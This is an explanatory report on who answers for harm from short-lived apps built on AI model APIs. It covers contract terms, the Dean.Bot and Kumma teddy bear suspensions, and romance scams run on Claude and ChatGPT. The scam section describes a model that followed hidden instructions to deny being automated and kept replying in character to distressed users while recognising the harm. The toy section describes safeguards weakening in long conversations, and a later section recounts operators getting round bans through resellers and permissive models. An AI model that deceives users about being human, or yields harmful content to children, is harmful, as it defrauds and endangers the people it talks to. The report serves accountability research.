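# Accountability for Short-Lived Apps Built on AI Model APIs

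## Wrapper apps and the contracts behind them

A wrapper app is an application whose main function comes from an AI model that another company runs on its own computers. The maker of the app writes instructions for the model, builds a screen for users to type into and usually adds a payment page. The app sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program communicate with another. A tutoring app, a companion chatbot and a tool for drafting legal letters can all use the same model and differ only in their instructions and appearance. Because the maker builds so little of the product, one person can launch such an app in a day and withdraw it just as quickly.

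Three parties matter in almost every case. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs the model and sells access to it. The deployer is the person or firm that runs the app and holds the account with the provider. The end user is whoever uses the app. When an app harms someone, each party has different information about what happened, and the end user has not signed the contract between the provider and the deployer.

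### One request, from the end user to the model and back

Suppose someone asks a diet-coaching app on her phone how long it is safe to fast. The app sends her question to a server that the deployer rents or owns, along with an identifier for her, which may be an email address or only a random number stored on the device. If she pays for the app, a card processor or mobile app store probably has her name even if the deployer does not.

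The server then builds the request. It puts the deployer's hidden instructions ("You are a friendly diet coach...") before her question, often adds the earlier conversation, and attaches an API key, a secret code that ties the request to the deployer's account and bill. The key identifies only the account, so unless the deployer adds a separate code for each user, the provider sees ten thousand people's questions as traffic from one customer. The requests also come from the deployer's server, so the provider does not see her phone's network address.

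Sometimes a reseller or gateway sits between the deployer and the provider, passing on requests from many deployers. Deployers often use one so that they can switch between models or pay a single bill. If the gateway sends requests under its own API key, it is the provider's customer, and the provider may not know that the diet app exists.

The provider checks the key, runs the model and sends back an answer. It may also run classifiers, smaller programs that look for forbidden content, and keep a temporary log to detect abuse. The answer returns through the deployer's server, which can shorten, filter or rewrite it before it appears on her screen. The provider's copy is therefore good evidence of what the model produced but weaker evidence of what she read.

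| Party | End user's identity | Deployer's identity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Knows it | Only what the app discloses | Her own messages and the answers on her screen, without the hidden instructions |
| Deployer | A login, an email address or a device number | Knows it | All of it, for as long as the deployer chooses to keep it |
| Gateway, if there is one | Usually unknown | Account and payment details | Passes through its systems; storage varies |
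| Model provider | Usually unknown, unless the deployer sends a code or the text gives it away | Account and payment details, or only the gateway's | The full request and the raw answer, while any log lasts |

No party has a complete row. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes this as a general feature of AI supply chains, where each actor can typically see and control only the parts it manages. The paper gives an invented example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database supplies his recent messages about deadlines, a second company's classifier labels the case a crisis, a language model writes a therapeutic reply, and the system files a formal report on him. Each component does roughly what its maker intended. Finding out later why a passing complaint became a personnel matter would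 require records from several organisations, and if the wrapper app has closed, its records may be lost.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) argue in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that it was reasonable in the early 2020s to build accountability around the team that developed an application. Now that so many applications depend on a few large models, they would spread accountability across model developers, application developers and users. Each party would answer for its own contribution and pass assurances down the chain through documentation, certification and contracts. This is sensible for a bank that buys a chatbot from an established supplier, but it works less well for the diet app, whose developer may no longer be around to answer for it.

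### What deployer and provider promise each other

The provider's standard API contract is the main link between the two companies. OpenAI's is called the Services Agreement, and the clauses described here come from the May 2025 text. OpenAI has since issued a version dated 1 January 2026, which has the same liability cap and much the same right of suspension, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), an automated record of changes to company terms. OpenAI (2026) also kept the ban on reselling accounts in an edition for US government buyers, approved in April 2026. Anthropic's equivalent is its *Commercial Terms of Service*. Google uses two documents, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and the older general terms for all its APIs, which Google (2021) last modified before it sold access to its Gemini models. If the two conflict, the Gemini terms prevail.

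**Responsibility for end users.** All three providers make the deployer responsible for end users' conduct. The OpenAI agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through its application, and "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Anthropic also makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, and requires it to warn users that factual statements in the answers may be false. Google requires developers to make their end users comply with the law and with Google's terms. The Gemini terms also make the developer responsible for generated content and for its use by anyone the developer shares it with.

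The providers differ more in what they let a deployer build. Google bars deployers from using Gemini in any app that people under 18 are likely to use, or to give medical advice. OpenAI allows minors to use its services if a parent or guardian consents. Under either age rule, it is up to the deployer to find out how old the users are.

**Suspension.** OpenAI and Anthropic can usually cut off a deployer much faster than they can end the contract. To terminate for a breach, OpenAI must give written notice and allow the customer thirty days to fix it. To suspend, it needs only a violation of the agreement or its policies, a legal requirement, or a "Security Emergency", which covers any use that could reasonably result in a credible risk of harm or in liability for OpenAI. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice before suspending, but may skip notice where necessary. Anthropic must normally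 give thirty days' notice before it terminates, but it may suspend if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Google may end the contract at any time and for any reason, and may suspend without notice if it reasonably believes that the developer is in violation. It also reserves the right to open and use the developer's app to check compliance, which is about the only provision in these contracts for the provider to look at the finished product.

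Under its agreement, OpenAI may ask a customer to suspend a single end user's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. But the agreement defines an end user's account as one under the customer's own OpenAI account, such as an employee's. Users of a wrapper app normally have a login with the app and none with OpenAI, so the reliable way to stop a harmful app is to cut off the deployer, which also cuts off every other user.

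**Indemnity.** An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses and legal costs. OpenAI's customers must defend it against any third-party claim related to their applications and pay the damages, even if they broke no rule. Anthropic's indemnity is somewhat narrower. Its customers must cover claims related to material that they or their users submit, or to use that violates Anthropic's policies, except to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach of law. Google requires developers that are businesses to indemnify it for misuse by them or their end users and for any content they route through the API.

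The providers' promises to their customers are narrow. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI protects API customers against claims that an answer infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer switched off or ignored the safety features. Anthropic's indemnity also covers only intellectual property claims. Neither indemnity covers a deployer whose diet app has put someone in hospital.

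The value of a deployer's indemnity depends on who the deployer is. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay damages, or if nobody can find or sue it, so that the threat of liability has little effect. An indemnity from a funded company with insurance shifts the cost of a lawsuit away from the provider, but if the deployer is a person with a prepaid card and a false name, a provider that loses the case bears the cost itself. In principle, this gives providers a reason to find out who their customers are, but only to the extent that they expect to lose such cases.

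OpenAI and Anthropic cap each party's liability at the fees the customer paid in the preceding twelve months. Google caps only its own liability, at six months of fees, and may choose to supply the API again instead of paying. A small deployer that spends $50 a month on model access could recover at most $600 from OpenAI or Anthropic and $300 from Google. The deployer's indemnity is uncapped in all three contracts, because OpenAI and Anthropic exempt indemnities from the cap and Google doesn't cap the deployer's liability. OpenAI also exempts gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

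OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all permit developers to sell apps built on their models, but they restrict selling access to the models themselves. OpenAI customers may not resell or lease access to their accounts, or buy, sell or transfer API keys. Anthropic forbids resale without its express approval. Google forbids developers to sublicense an API or to offer others a product that functions substantially as the API does.

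Some resale is authorised, and its form affects how easily a deployer can be traced. The OpenAI agreement lets customers order and pay through a reseller while holding their own OpenAI account, so OpenAI still knows the deployer. If a gateway sends everyone's requests under a single key, the provider sees only the gateway's name, and finding the deployer depends on the gateway's records. If someone trades keys against the rules, the account may be in the name of a person who has never heard of the app.

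### Usage policies and their enforcement

Each of these contracts incorporates a usage policy, the provider's list of forbidden uses. Operators of public computers and social networks had such lists long before language models existed. In 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that companies publish usage rules for language models, and by the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, seven large companies were describing their policies against misuse to governments. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, April 2024), a Stanford survey, compared the policies of 30 developers. Most banned much the same things, including fraud, harassment, malware and sexual or violent content, but only eight prohibited uses such as legal, medical or financial advice. AI21 Labs forbade customers to post generated text automatically where more than 100 people might see it.

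A model developer can enforce its usage policy against a deployer because the policy is written into a contract or licence. The usual penalty is loss of access, but the developer is not obliged to enforce the policy. Klyman cites an earlier Stanford index of ten leading developers, in which only three disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification for enforcement actions. He also notes that large customers may negotiate private contracts with different restrictions, so the published policy is an imperfect guide to what a given app may do. Still, he argues that a clear rule deters people even when enforcement has gaps, since most companies and users are not bad actors. This is probably right about most deployers, though those who plan to disappear within a month are the least likely to be deterred.

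Those figures are from 2023 and 2024, and providers have since published more about bans. Legally, the policies are still promises from the deployer to the provider.

### Why the end user is outside the contract

Ordinarily, a contract binds only the parties who made it, and only they can enforce it. Some legal systems let an outsider enforce a promise that the parties meant for the outsider's benefit, but OpenAI and Google explicitly exclude such rights. OpenAI's agreement gives rights only to OpenAI and the customer, and Google's excludes third-party rights. Anthropic describes its terms as an agreement between itself and the customer, and reserves the service for business use. So if a provider bans dangerous diet advice and a deployer sells it anyway, the deployer has broken a promise to the provider. A person who followed the advice cannot sue on that promise, even though the ban protects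 people like them.

An injured user may have a contract with the deployer, if the app had terms of service and there is still a person or company that can be held to them. She may also have claims in negligence or product liability, which need no contract, and a liability cap agreed between two companies does not by itself bind her. But she has to know whom to pursue, and the contracts make this slightly harder. Under the OpenAI agreement, neither side may make public statements about the relationship without the other's written permission, so strictly speaking an app may not advertise whose model it runs on unless OpenAI agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat prompts and answers as the customer's confidential information, which they may disclose where the law requires it, so she would generally need a court or an authority to order disclosure.

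When an agreement ends, OpenAI must normally delete the customer's content within thirty days, but it may retain content that broke the rules. If it suspended or terminated the customer, it may also share information about that content where this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. The clause permits OpenAI to do this, but end users cannot require it to.

### How many there are and how long they last

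Nobody has a full count of wrapper apps, because there is no register, an app doesn't have to disclose its provider, and one API key can serve several apps. Researchers have instead counted custom GPTs, which are similar. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with instructions and files and can share through OpenAI's store. It is easier to trace than a wrapper app because its builder and users all have OpenAI accounts.

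In January 2024, two months after announcing GPTs, OpenAI reported in *Introducing the GPT Store* that users had created more than 3 million of them. Far fewer were easy to find. *LLM App Store Analysis* (2024) gives the sizes of four independent directories on 1 April 2024, which ranged from 103,739 GPTs to 801,185. The directories were all trying to list the same thing, so this nearly eightfold difference is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

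The share that the directories missed was presumably private or abandoned, though *LLM App Store Analysis* offers no breakdown that would settle it.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) tracks a 5% sample of GPTs, which grew to nearly 9,000 in the first month and about 12,500 by the end of the second. People created new GPTs more slowly after 19 January 2024, perhaps because the novelty had worn off and there was little money to be made. The study also gives the closest available figure for disappearances, 1,813 GPTs that were inaccessible or missing from the store, but this is a count at one moment, without dates or causes. OpenAI's *Service terms* let it remove a GPT at any time without notice. Builders can do the same with their own GPTs, and outsiders can't tell who removed one.

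Measuring the typical lifetime of a wrapper app would require checking the same listings repeatedly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, which they describe as the first comprehensive study of these apps over time. They monitored three GPT stores for ten months. But even good survival data for GPTs would be a poor guide to wrapper apps, because a GPT costs nothing to leave online, while a wrapper app's developer has to pay for its server and model. No reliable figure for the typical lifetime of a wrapper app has surfaced, so although these apps can be short-lived, how many of them are is unknown. The dated listings in mobile app stores might make it possible to estimate a typical lifetime.

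### Three ways to disappear

An app that has gone offline may still have a traceable owner. If a registered company runs out of money or drops a product after bad publicity, its name and directors are still on record, and it may have an insurer. The problems are then mostly a lack of money and missing records, which can disappear with the servers when the company stops paying for them. A milder problem arises when a company stays open but changes model supplier. The app keeps its name and appearance while a different model produces the answers, so anyone who tests it after a complaint may be testing the wrong model.

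Other operators were never identifiable. OpenAI requires accurate account details, Anthropic requires customers to cooperate when it asks to verify their identity, and Google forbids developers from hiding who they are. Honest customers will follow these terms, and providers can cut off those who don't, but a breach doesn't reveal who is behind a false name. OpenAI and Anthropic may also require prepayment, which gives them one less reason to check identities because they have no unpaid bills to collect. The remaining evidence is payment details, network addresses and the times of requests.

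A suspended app can return because suspension applies to an account, and the operator can open another, switch providers or go through a gateway. The new app may have a different name and web address but the same hidden instructions, code and payment destination. Linking the two apps depends on who holds these details and whether they compare them, which is difficult when the old and new accounts are with different companies.

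### Four questions for each case

The cases that follow differ in almost every detail, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

The provider's own classifiers might detect the harm, or a journalist, a researcher, the police or the person who was hurt might notice it. Knowing how it was discovered helps show how much of the policing providers do on their own initiative.

A provider may be able to identify an app's deployer but not its end user, a victim may know the app but not its owner, and an account name may not be traceable to anyone.

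After a short-lived app shuts down, prompts and answers, account and payment data, and copies that users saved can remain for different lengths of time, and different parties can hold them.

Losing API access penalizes a deployer but does not compensate the person harmed.

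## Dean.Bot and the Kumma teddy bear: developers suspended after outside reports

OpenAI suspended two developers whose products were already in the news. In January 2024 it suspended Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating a presidential candidate, and in November 2025 it suspended FoloToy, a Singapore company that sold a talking teddy bear. Neither company was hiding, so OpenAI did not have to trace them. The two cases are therefore a fair test of what suspension can achieve when the developer is easy to identify.

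### The Dean Phillips chatbot

Dean Phillips, a congressman from Minnesota, was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, started a super PAC called We Deserve Better to support him. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to a candidate's campaign. According to Rappler's *OpenAI suspends bot developer congressman Dean Phillips*, a Reuters report, the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman gave the committee $1 million. The committee hired Delphi, which makes AI "clones" of people, to build a version of Phillips that could talk to voters in real time on the website Dean.Bot.

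The bot carried a disclaimer that it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips, according to NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024). The disclaimer may have kept voters from being fooled, but the bot still violated OpenAI's usage policy, which banned political campaigning even by apps that disclosed that they were AI.

OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late on Friday 19 January, four days before the New Hampshire primary, after The Washington Post ran an article on the bot. The date comes from the Reuters copy in 21st Century Chronicle. On Saturday the Post reported the suspension, and OpenAI told Reuters that it had removed an account that was "knowingly violating our API usage policies", which disallow campaigning and impersonating someone without consent. On Sunday Delphi posted on X that it had misread the terms. Its co-founder Dara Ladjevardian gave the Post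 a similar explanation, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate*, saying the company had "incorrectly" believed that a committee supporting Phillips could use its platform to clone him.

OpenAI and Delphi disagree about whether Delphi knew it was breaking the rules, and outsiders cannot settle the question. OpenAI published nothing to support the word "knowingly", such as an earlier warning or a message from Delphi. Ladjevardian's account is believable for a small start-up, although Delphi had agreed to follow the policy that contained the ban.

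OpenAI penalized only Delphi. The committee had commissioned the bot, but its contract was with Delphi, so it had no OpenAI account to suspend. Krisiloff had once been chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Any other clones that Delphi ran through the same account would also have lost access to OpenAI's models.

Reporters described the suspension as OpenAI's first known action against misuse in a political campaign. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, classed the case as a "hazard", its term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. OECD's *OpenAI Shuts Down Dean Phillips Impersonation Bot for Campaign Misuse* (2024) explains that the bot came down before anyone had confirmed harm. That is a reasonable reading of the press coverage, but the conversations themselves would be the best evidence. If the bot told a voter something false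 about Phillips's positions, Delphi's records might show it, as might OpenAI's for as long as it kept them. Neither company published any of the conversations.

### How PIRG tested the toys

The Kumma case began when the US PIRG Education Fund, a non-profit consumer group, bought four toys with AI chatbots inside for the 2025 edition of its annual report on dangerous toys. The group has published the report for forty years, mostly on hazards such as lead and small parts. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests of the AI toys, which covered inappropriate content, features that encourage prolonged use, privacy and parental controls.

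One of the four, a small plastic robot called Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to be tested. The others were Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the AI model of the same name; Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a screen; and FoloToy's Kumma, a stuffed bear with a speaker zipped inside. All three sent what they heard over the internet to a commercial language model, so each was in effect a wrapper app built into a toy.

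The researchers asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and how to use some of them. They also asked about sex, drugs, violence and religion. They asked some of these questions early in a conversation and others during conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. The long conversations mattered because chatbots' safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025. Where a toy had an age setting, the researchers commonly set it to five.

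| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | FoloToy's Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and advertised ages | $99, ages 3–12 | $199, ages 5–10 | $99, no age given |
| Model | Unclear; Curio lists OpenAI and Perplexity as recipients of data | Unclear | GPT-4o by default, with others on a menu |
| Dangerous objects it helped to locate | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags |
| Mature topics in long conversations | Kept clear limits | Remembered too little for a long conversation | Discussed sex in explicit detail |
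| Parents' view of conversations | Full transcripts, kept for 90 days | Activity summaries only | None |

In short exchanges, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. In longer ones, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, it explained sexual practices in detail, asked about the user's preferences and introduced explicit ideas that the researchers had not mentioned. The bear also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, after the researchers had switched it to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Some later coverage confused the two models. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* also attributes the advice on finding knives and pills to Mistral, but Murray and colleagues say it came from GPT-4o, the default. When an app can switch between models, a complaint has to record which one was running,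 or it may reach the wrong provider.

PIRG acknowledges that its tests have limits. The testers were adults, the toys answered the same question differently at different times, and a young child is unlikely to bring up the sexual terms that led to the worst conversations. The knife question is more worrying because a four-year-old might well ask, "Where can I find knives in the house?" Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block before advising the child to ask an adult.

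Before publishing, PIRG had also asked OpenAI what it thought of companies putting its models in children's toys. OpenAI referred the researchers to its usage policies, which require deployers to keep minors safe. It said it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations, and confirmed that it does not allow users under 13 on any of its models. PIRG could not determine whether toymakers had to use the detection tools or whether they were using them.

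### Suspension, audit and return to sale

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later without disclosing the terms, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. In a statement reproduced in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for "violating our policies" and cited its ban on using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. OpenAI added that these rules apply to every developer using its API and that it monitors and enforces them.

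FoloToy stopped selling the bear and the rest of its AI toys. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company was "conducting an internal safety audit" (*Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*). FoloToy's website still listed the bear at $99 but marked it as sold out.

The toys were on sale again on Monday 24 November. FoloToy said that after a "full week" of review and testing, it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Futurism that a week seemed "on the short side" and that the real question was whether the changes had worked. FoloToy had named no outside auditor and published no test results, so outsiders could find out only by testing the bear again.

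PIRG did so within weeks and reported that, by 11 December, Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual fetishes. PIRG tested the bear again for its 2026 report, along with six other toys, and found that it now cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

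### Which model the bear used after its return

Reporters who looked at FoloToy's website in late November 2025 gave different accounts of what the bear ran on. Landymore opened the web portal where owners choose the bear's model and found GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, both of which OpenAI had released that month. He inferred that the suspension was over. AFP, in a story that Malay Mail (2025) carried on 28 November, wrote that the bear "first ran on" GPT-4o and that FoloToy's site now listed Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Particle News' *AI teddy bear returns to sale as confusion grows* notes that the South China Morning Post reported the same.

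The reports do not necessarily contradict each other. Coze is a service for building chatbots, and such services can pass requests to models from several companies. A bear "powered by Coze" could in principle still get its answers from an OpenAI model, with ByteDance as the account holder. Or it could use another company's model by default and offer GPT-5.1 as an option. The menu is limited evidence because it lists the models an owner may select, but doesn't show which one answers by default or whose API key is billed.

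OpenAI and FoloToy did not reply when Futurism asked whether OpenAI had formally restored access. The evidence shows only that GPT-5.1 was listed as a model option within about two weeks of the suspension. The default model and any conditions OpenAI may have set remain unknown. If OpenAI did readmit FoloToy, parents deciding whether to trust the bear would want to know whether it required a newer model, a content filter or an age warning.

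FoloToy could have changed supplier even without Coze, because Kumma was built to work with more than one. On the day of the suspension, the toy's menu already included Mistral, whose model had supplied the match-lighting instructions. Cutting off GPT-4o did not affect access to that model. Deployers can easily design an app this way and have good commercial reasons to do so, such as price and protection against outages. The same design means that a suspension by one provider need not take the product off the market. FoloToy's own decision to stop sales did more to take Kumma off the market than the suspension did.

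### Whether suspension works

OpenAI acted quickly in both cases, cutting off Delphi before the primary and FoloToy a day after PIRG's report. A court or regulator would probably have taken months, and neither suspension required proof that a particular person had been harmed. Kumma also improved and stayed better for at least a year. A defender of suspension could contrast Kumma with Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which gave sexually explicit answers in PIRG's tests in December 2025. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG found the same kind of answers in 2026.

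This comparison is suggestive, but it involves only one toy on each side. Within a fortnight, FoloToy lost its access to OpenAI, withdrew its products, received a lot of bad publicity and apparently changed models. Landymore thinks replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 accounted for most of the improvement. If he is right, FoloToy could have made the bear safer without being suspended, though it had shown no sign of doing so before the report.

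Before OpenAI can suspend a deployer, someone also has to connect the product in the shop to an API account, which may belong to a gateway. When Ars Technica asked about the Alilo bunny, OpenAI was still checking whether Alilo used its API. FoloToy told customers which model it used, and this openness made it easier to punish than Alilo.

PIRG welcomed the action against FoloToy but replied that removing one product was no systemic fix. Its own tests support this, since at least three of the four toys it bought in 2025 seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI announced action against only one of them. However, Curio's Grok performed much better than Kumma, so OpenAI had less reason to intervene. PIRG's deeper objection is that OpenAI does not offer its own chatbot to children under 13, but lets other companies build toys for them and relies on those companies to make the model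 suitable. Park (2026), in *AI chatbots aren't for kids*, a message to PIRG's supporters, argues that AI companies should not be able to "outsource" child safety to businesses the public knows nothing about.

A stricter rule, such as Google's ban on Gemini apps for under-18s, might not be enough either. Murray and colleagues point to a Google case study that seems to describe Gemini as part of the safeguards for Miko's children's robots. Google may supply Miko under different terms, and using a model to filter a toy's answers is arguably better than not filtering them. But parents can learn little from the published ban about where Gemini is used.

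Strong evidence supports PIRG's claims about the market as a whole. A year after Kumma's suspension, a coalition of child-safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Many were advertised for children as young as three, although their age settings read 16 to 18. In PIRG's 2026 tests, a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Cross again blamed AI companies that say their chatbots are not for children but leave "unvetted third parties" to make them safe.

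Suspension is still a reasonable response to one deployer that has broken the rules, and the threat of it may discipline others. But a provider that relies on consumer groups to find offending products will miss most of them. OpenAI says that it monitors its API, and it may well suspend many deployers without publicity, so two public cases cannot show how much it catches by itself. In Kumma's case, though, the explicit conversations passed through OpenAI's systems, and the announced suspension came only after PIRG had published them. It is also not public whether FoloToy or Delphi first received the kind of warning that OpenAI's standard procedure provides for.

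Amazon made the next large intervention. On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026) announced the campaign for the advocacy group Fairplay. By 3 December, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Curio, Miko, Alilo and GoLabs. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company as saying that brands selling AI toys must be "pre-approved" and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay said that a few toys had been missed and that it did not know how the approval would work.

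A retailer's ban applies to the toy itself, so a toy maker can't get around it by switching models, as it could with a model provider's ban. It also covers many brands at once, including some that had done fairly well in PIRG's tests. But it covers only what the retailer sells. PIRG bought Kumma from FoloToy's own website, so an Amazon ban would not have stopped the purchase.

### Families and voters who had already used the products

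Suspending FoloToy did not help identify the children who had already talked to the bear, and OpenAI probably did not have their names. FoloToy sold the bear online and shipped it, so it must have had customers' names and addresses at some point. Matching an order to a conversation would have been harder. PIRG's researchers could talk to Kumma before setting anything up, and they found no policy explaining what data FoloToy kept or for how long.

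Parents were in an even worse position. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring a child's experience, but PIRG found that it offered no information about how the child had used the toy. A mother who read about the bear in November 2025 could not have checked what it had told her daughter in October. With Curio's toy, she could have read the transcripts for 90 days. The deployers' choices caused this difference. Because nobody had kept a record of the bear's conversations, OpenAI could not recover one by suspending FoloToy.

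Neither Delphi's suspension nor FoloToy's came with compensation. FoloToy announced a halt to sales and an audit, which AFP called a recall, but no refunds for bears already sold. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay a year later asked them to warn families who had already bought chatbot toys and to offer refunds. A family seeking damages would have to bring its own claim, perhaps under the liability rules for physical products that contain software. It would need to show what the bear had said and what harm had followed, probably without a transcript.

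A regulator might have had an easier case on privacy. US law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data, and PIRG reports that its researchers could use the bear without FoloToy asking for that consent. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission took action against another toymaker, Apitor, for allegedly collecting children's locations without parental consent. Combs (2025) reported that PIRG has called for enforcing existing law alongside new rules. A privacy case would punish the data collection but would not address the bear's advice about knives and sex.

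OpenAI published its conclusion in both cases but not its evidence. It did not say whether it had found the conversations in its own logs or relied on the press and PIRG, how many similar conversations there were, or whether any involved real children. It had reasons for discretion, since the prompts and answers were its customers' confidential information and some may have come from minors. Publishing a count without names or text would have avoided most of that difficulty. Parents would have learned whether the failure PIRG found was rare or common, and any other provider that FoloToy approached for a replacement model would have found the count useful.

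## Romance-scam services and Microsoft's Azure lawsuit: operators who hid their identity

Delphi and FoloToy had company names, websites and executives who spoke to reporters. People who run romance scams, in which someone feigns love for a target to get money, hide their identities. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described romance scams that used their models, but neither has published an operator's name. Microsoft did name people in a group that sold access to an image generator, but it needed a federal lawsuit to identify them.

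### A bot for scammers, a set of dating apps and a fake agency

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a bot for romance scammers on the messaging app Telegram. Scammers could use it to write compliments to their targets, or to message people in the US, Japan and Korea in their own languages. The bot offered several companies' models. It advertised Anthropic's model, Claude, as its "high EQ model", meaning the one best at emotional replies, and used others to produce images for fake profiles. More than 10,000 people used the bot each month, but that figure doesn't show how many victims they had.

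Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that dealt with its victims directly, through more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the US. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude powered about three in four profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. Users who ran out of messages and matches bought more with in-app coins.

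In hidden instructions, the studio told the model never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for video calls and to take each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. For users who wanted proof, the studio hired real people to appear on video and follow them back on social media. These workers chose each message from three suggestions that another AI model had written. The studio's software also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

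Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the deception, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. An instruction never to admit to being a machine is surely a clue, but honest role-play apps may use the same one. The fraud was telling customers that the people were real, and the studio did this in its advertising, which would not appear in the API traffic a classifier reads. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model still replied in character.

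OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the fake agency, called Klub Romantis, very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted people in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a live AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions" that would win them a companion. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200) to correct an invented data error. OpenAI's caption gives the sum as $12,000, apparently by mistake. When a victim had paid all he could, the scammers blocked him. OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

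| | Telegram bot | Dating apps | Klub Romantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What alerted the provider | A lead from an independent researcher | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bans announced | None in the published entry | All accounts and organisations linked to the studio, including employees' own accounts | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer |
| Whom the provider told | Not stated | Apple, Google and other AI labs | Not stated for this case |
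| Other models available to the operator | Several, already on the bot's menu | At least two, already in use for suggested replies and images | None reported, though any capable chatbot would do |

The missing ban in the first column may be an omission, since other entries in the same report announce bans. Alternatively, the bot may have reached Claude through a reseller and Anthropic could not find the account. Outside leads matter in such cases. OpenAI began investigating another Cambodian scam network after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

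### What a ban can stop

A ban interrupts an app only if the app calls the provider's model while running. The receptionist chatbot and the dating personas did this, so every reply required a new request from a working account. Code that a model has already written can keep running after the account is banned.

In Anthropic's clearest example of the difference, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to write a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledged that this did not affect the deployed platform, which runs on local computers with a locally installed model. Anthropic's 2025 report also describes a shop for stolen payment cards whose owner used Claude to maintain and improve the site. Banning him would not close the shop, though he would have to fix bugs without Claude.

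The dating studio used Claude both to build the apps and to run the personas. After the ban, it still had the apps, the customers and the hired workers. It could have moved its hidden instructions to another company's model with little effort, since they were ordinary text. Anthropic made this harder by alerting the other labs whose models the studio used. But some capable models are free to download and run without an account, so no company can ban a customer from using them.

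The studio could also have tried to come back to Claude. It got its access through resellers in China that rotated it among many accounts, so losing one account had little effect. In another case from the 2026 report, Anthropic banned a platform in May 2026 that was selling access to life scientists in countries where Claude is not available, and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic. The operator had access again within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions under new identities and had arranged for biology questions to go to more permissive models.

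Apple and Google were probably better placed than Anthropic to stop the dating apps. A phone app needs a store listing whichever model it uses, and the stores hold the publisher's account details. The studio had built its apps to behave differently during store review. Anthropic gave both companies the publisher identities and details of this evasion. It has not reported whether they removed the apps, or whether the personas were running again on a different model.

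### Storm-2139 and the owners of the stolen keys

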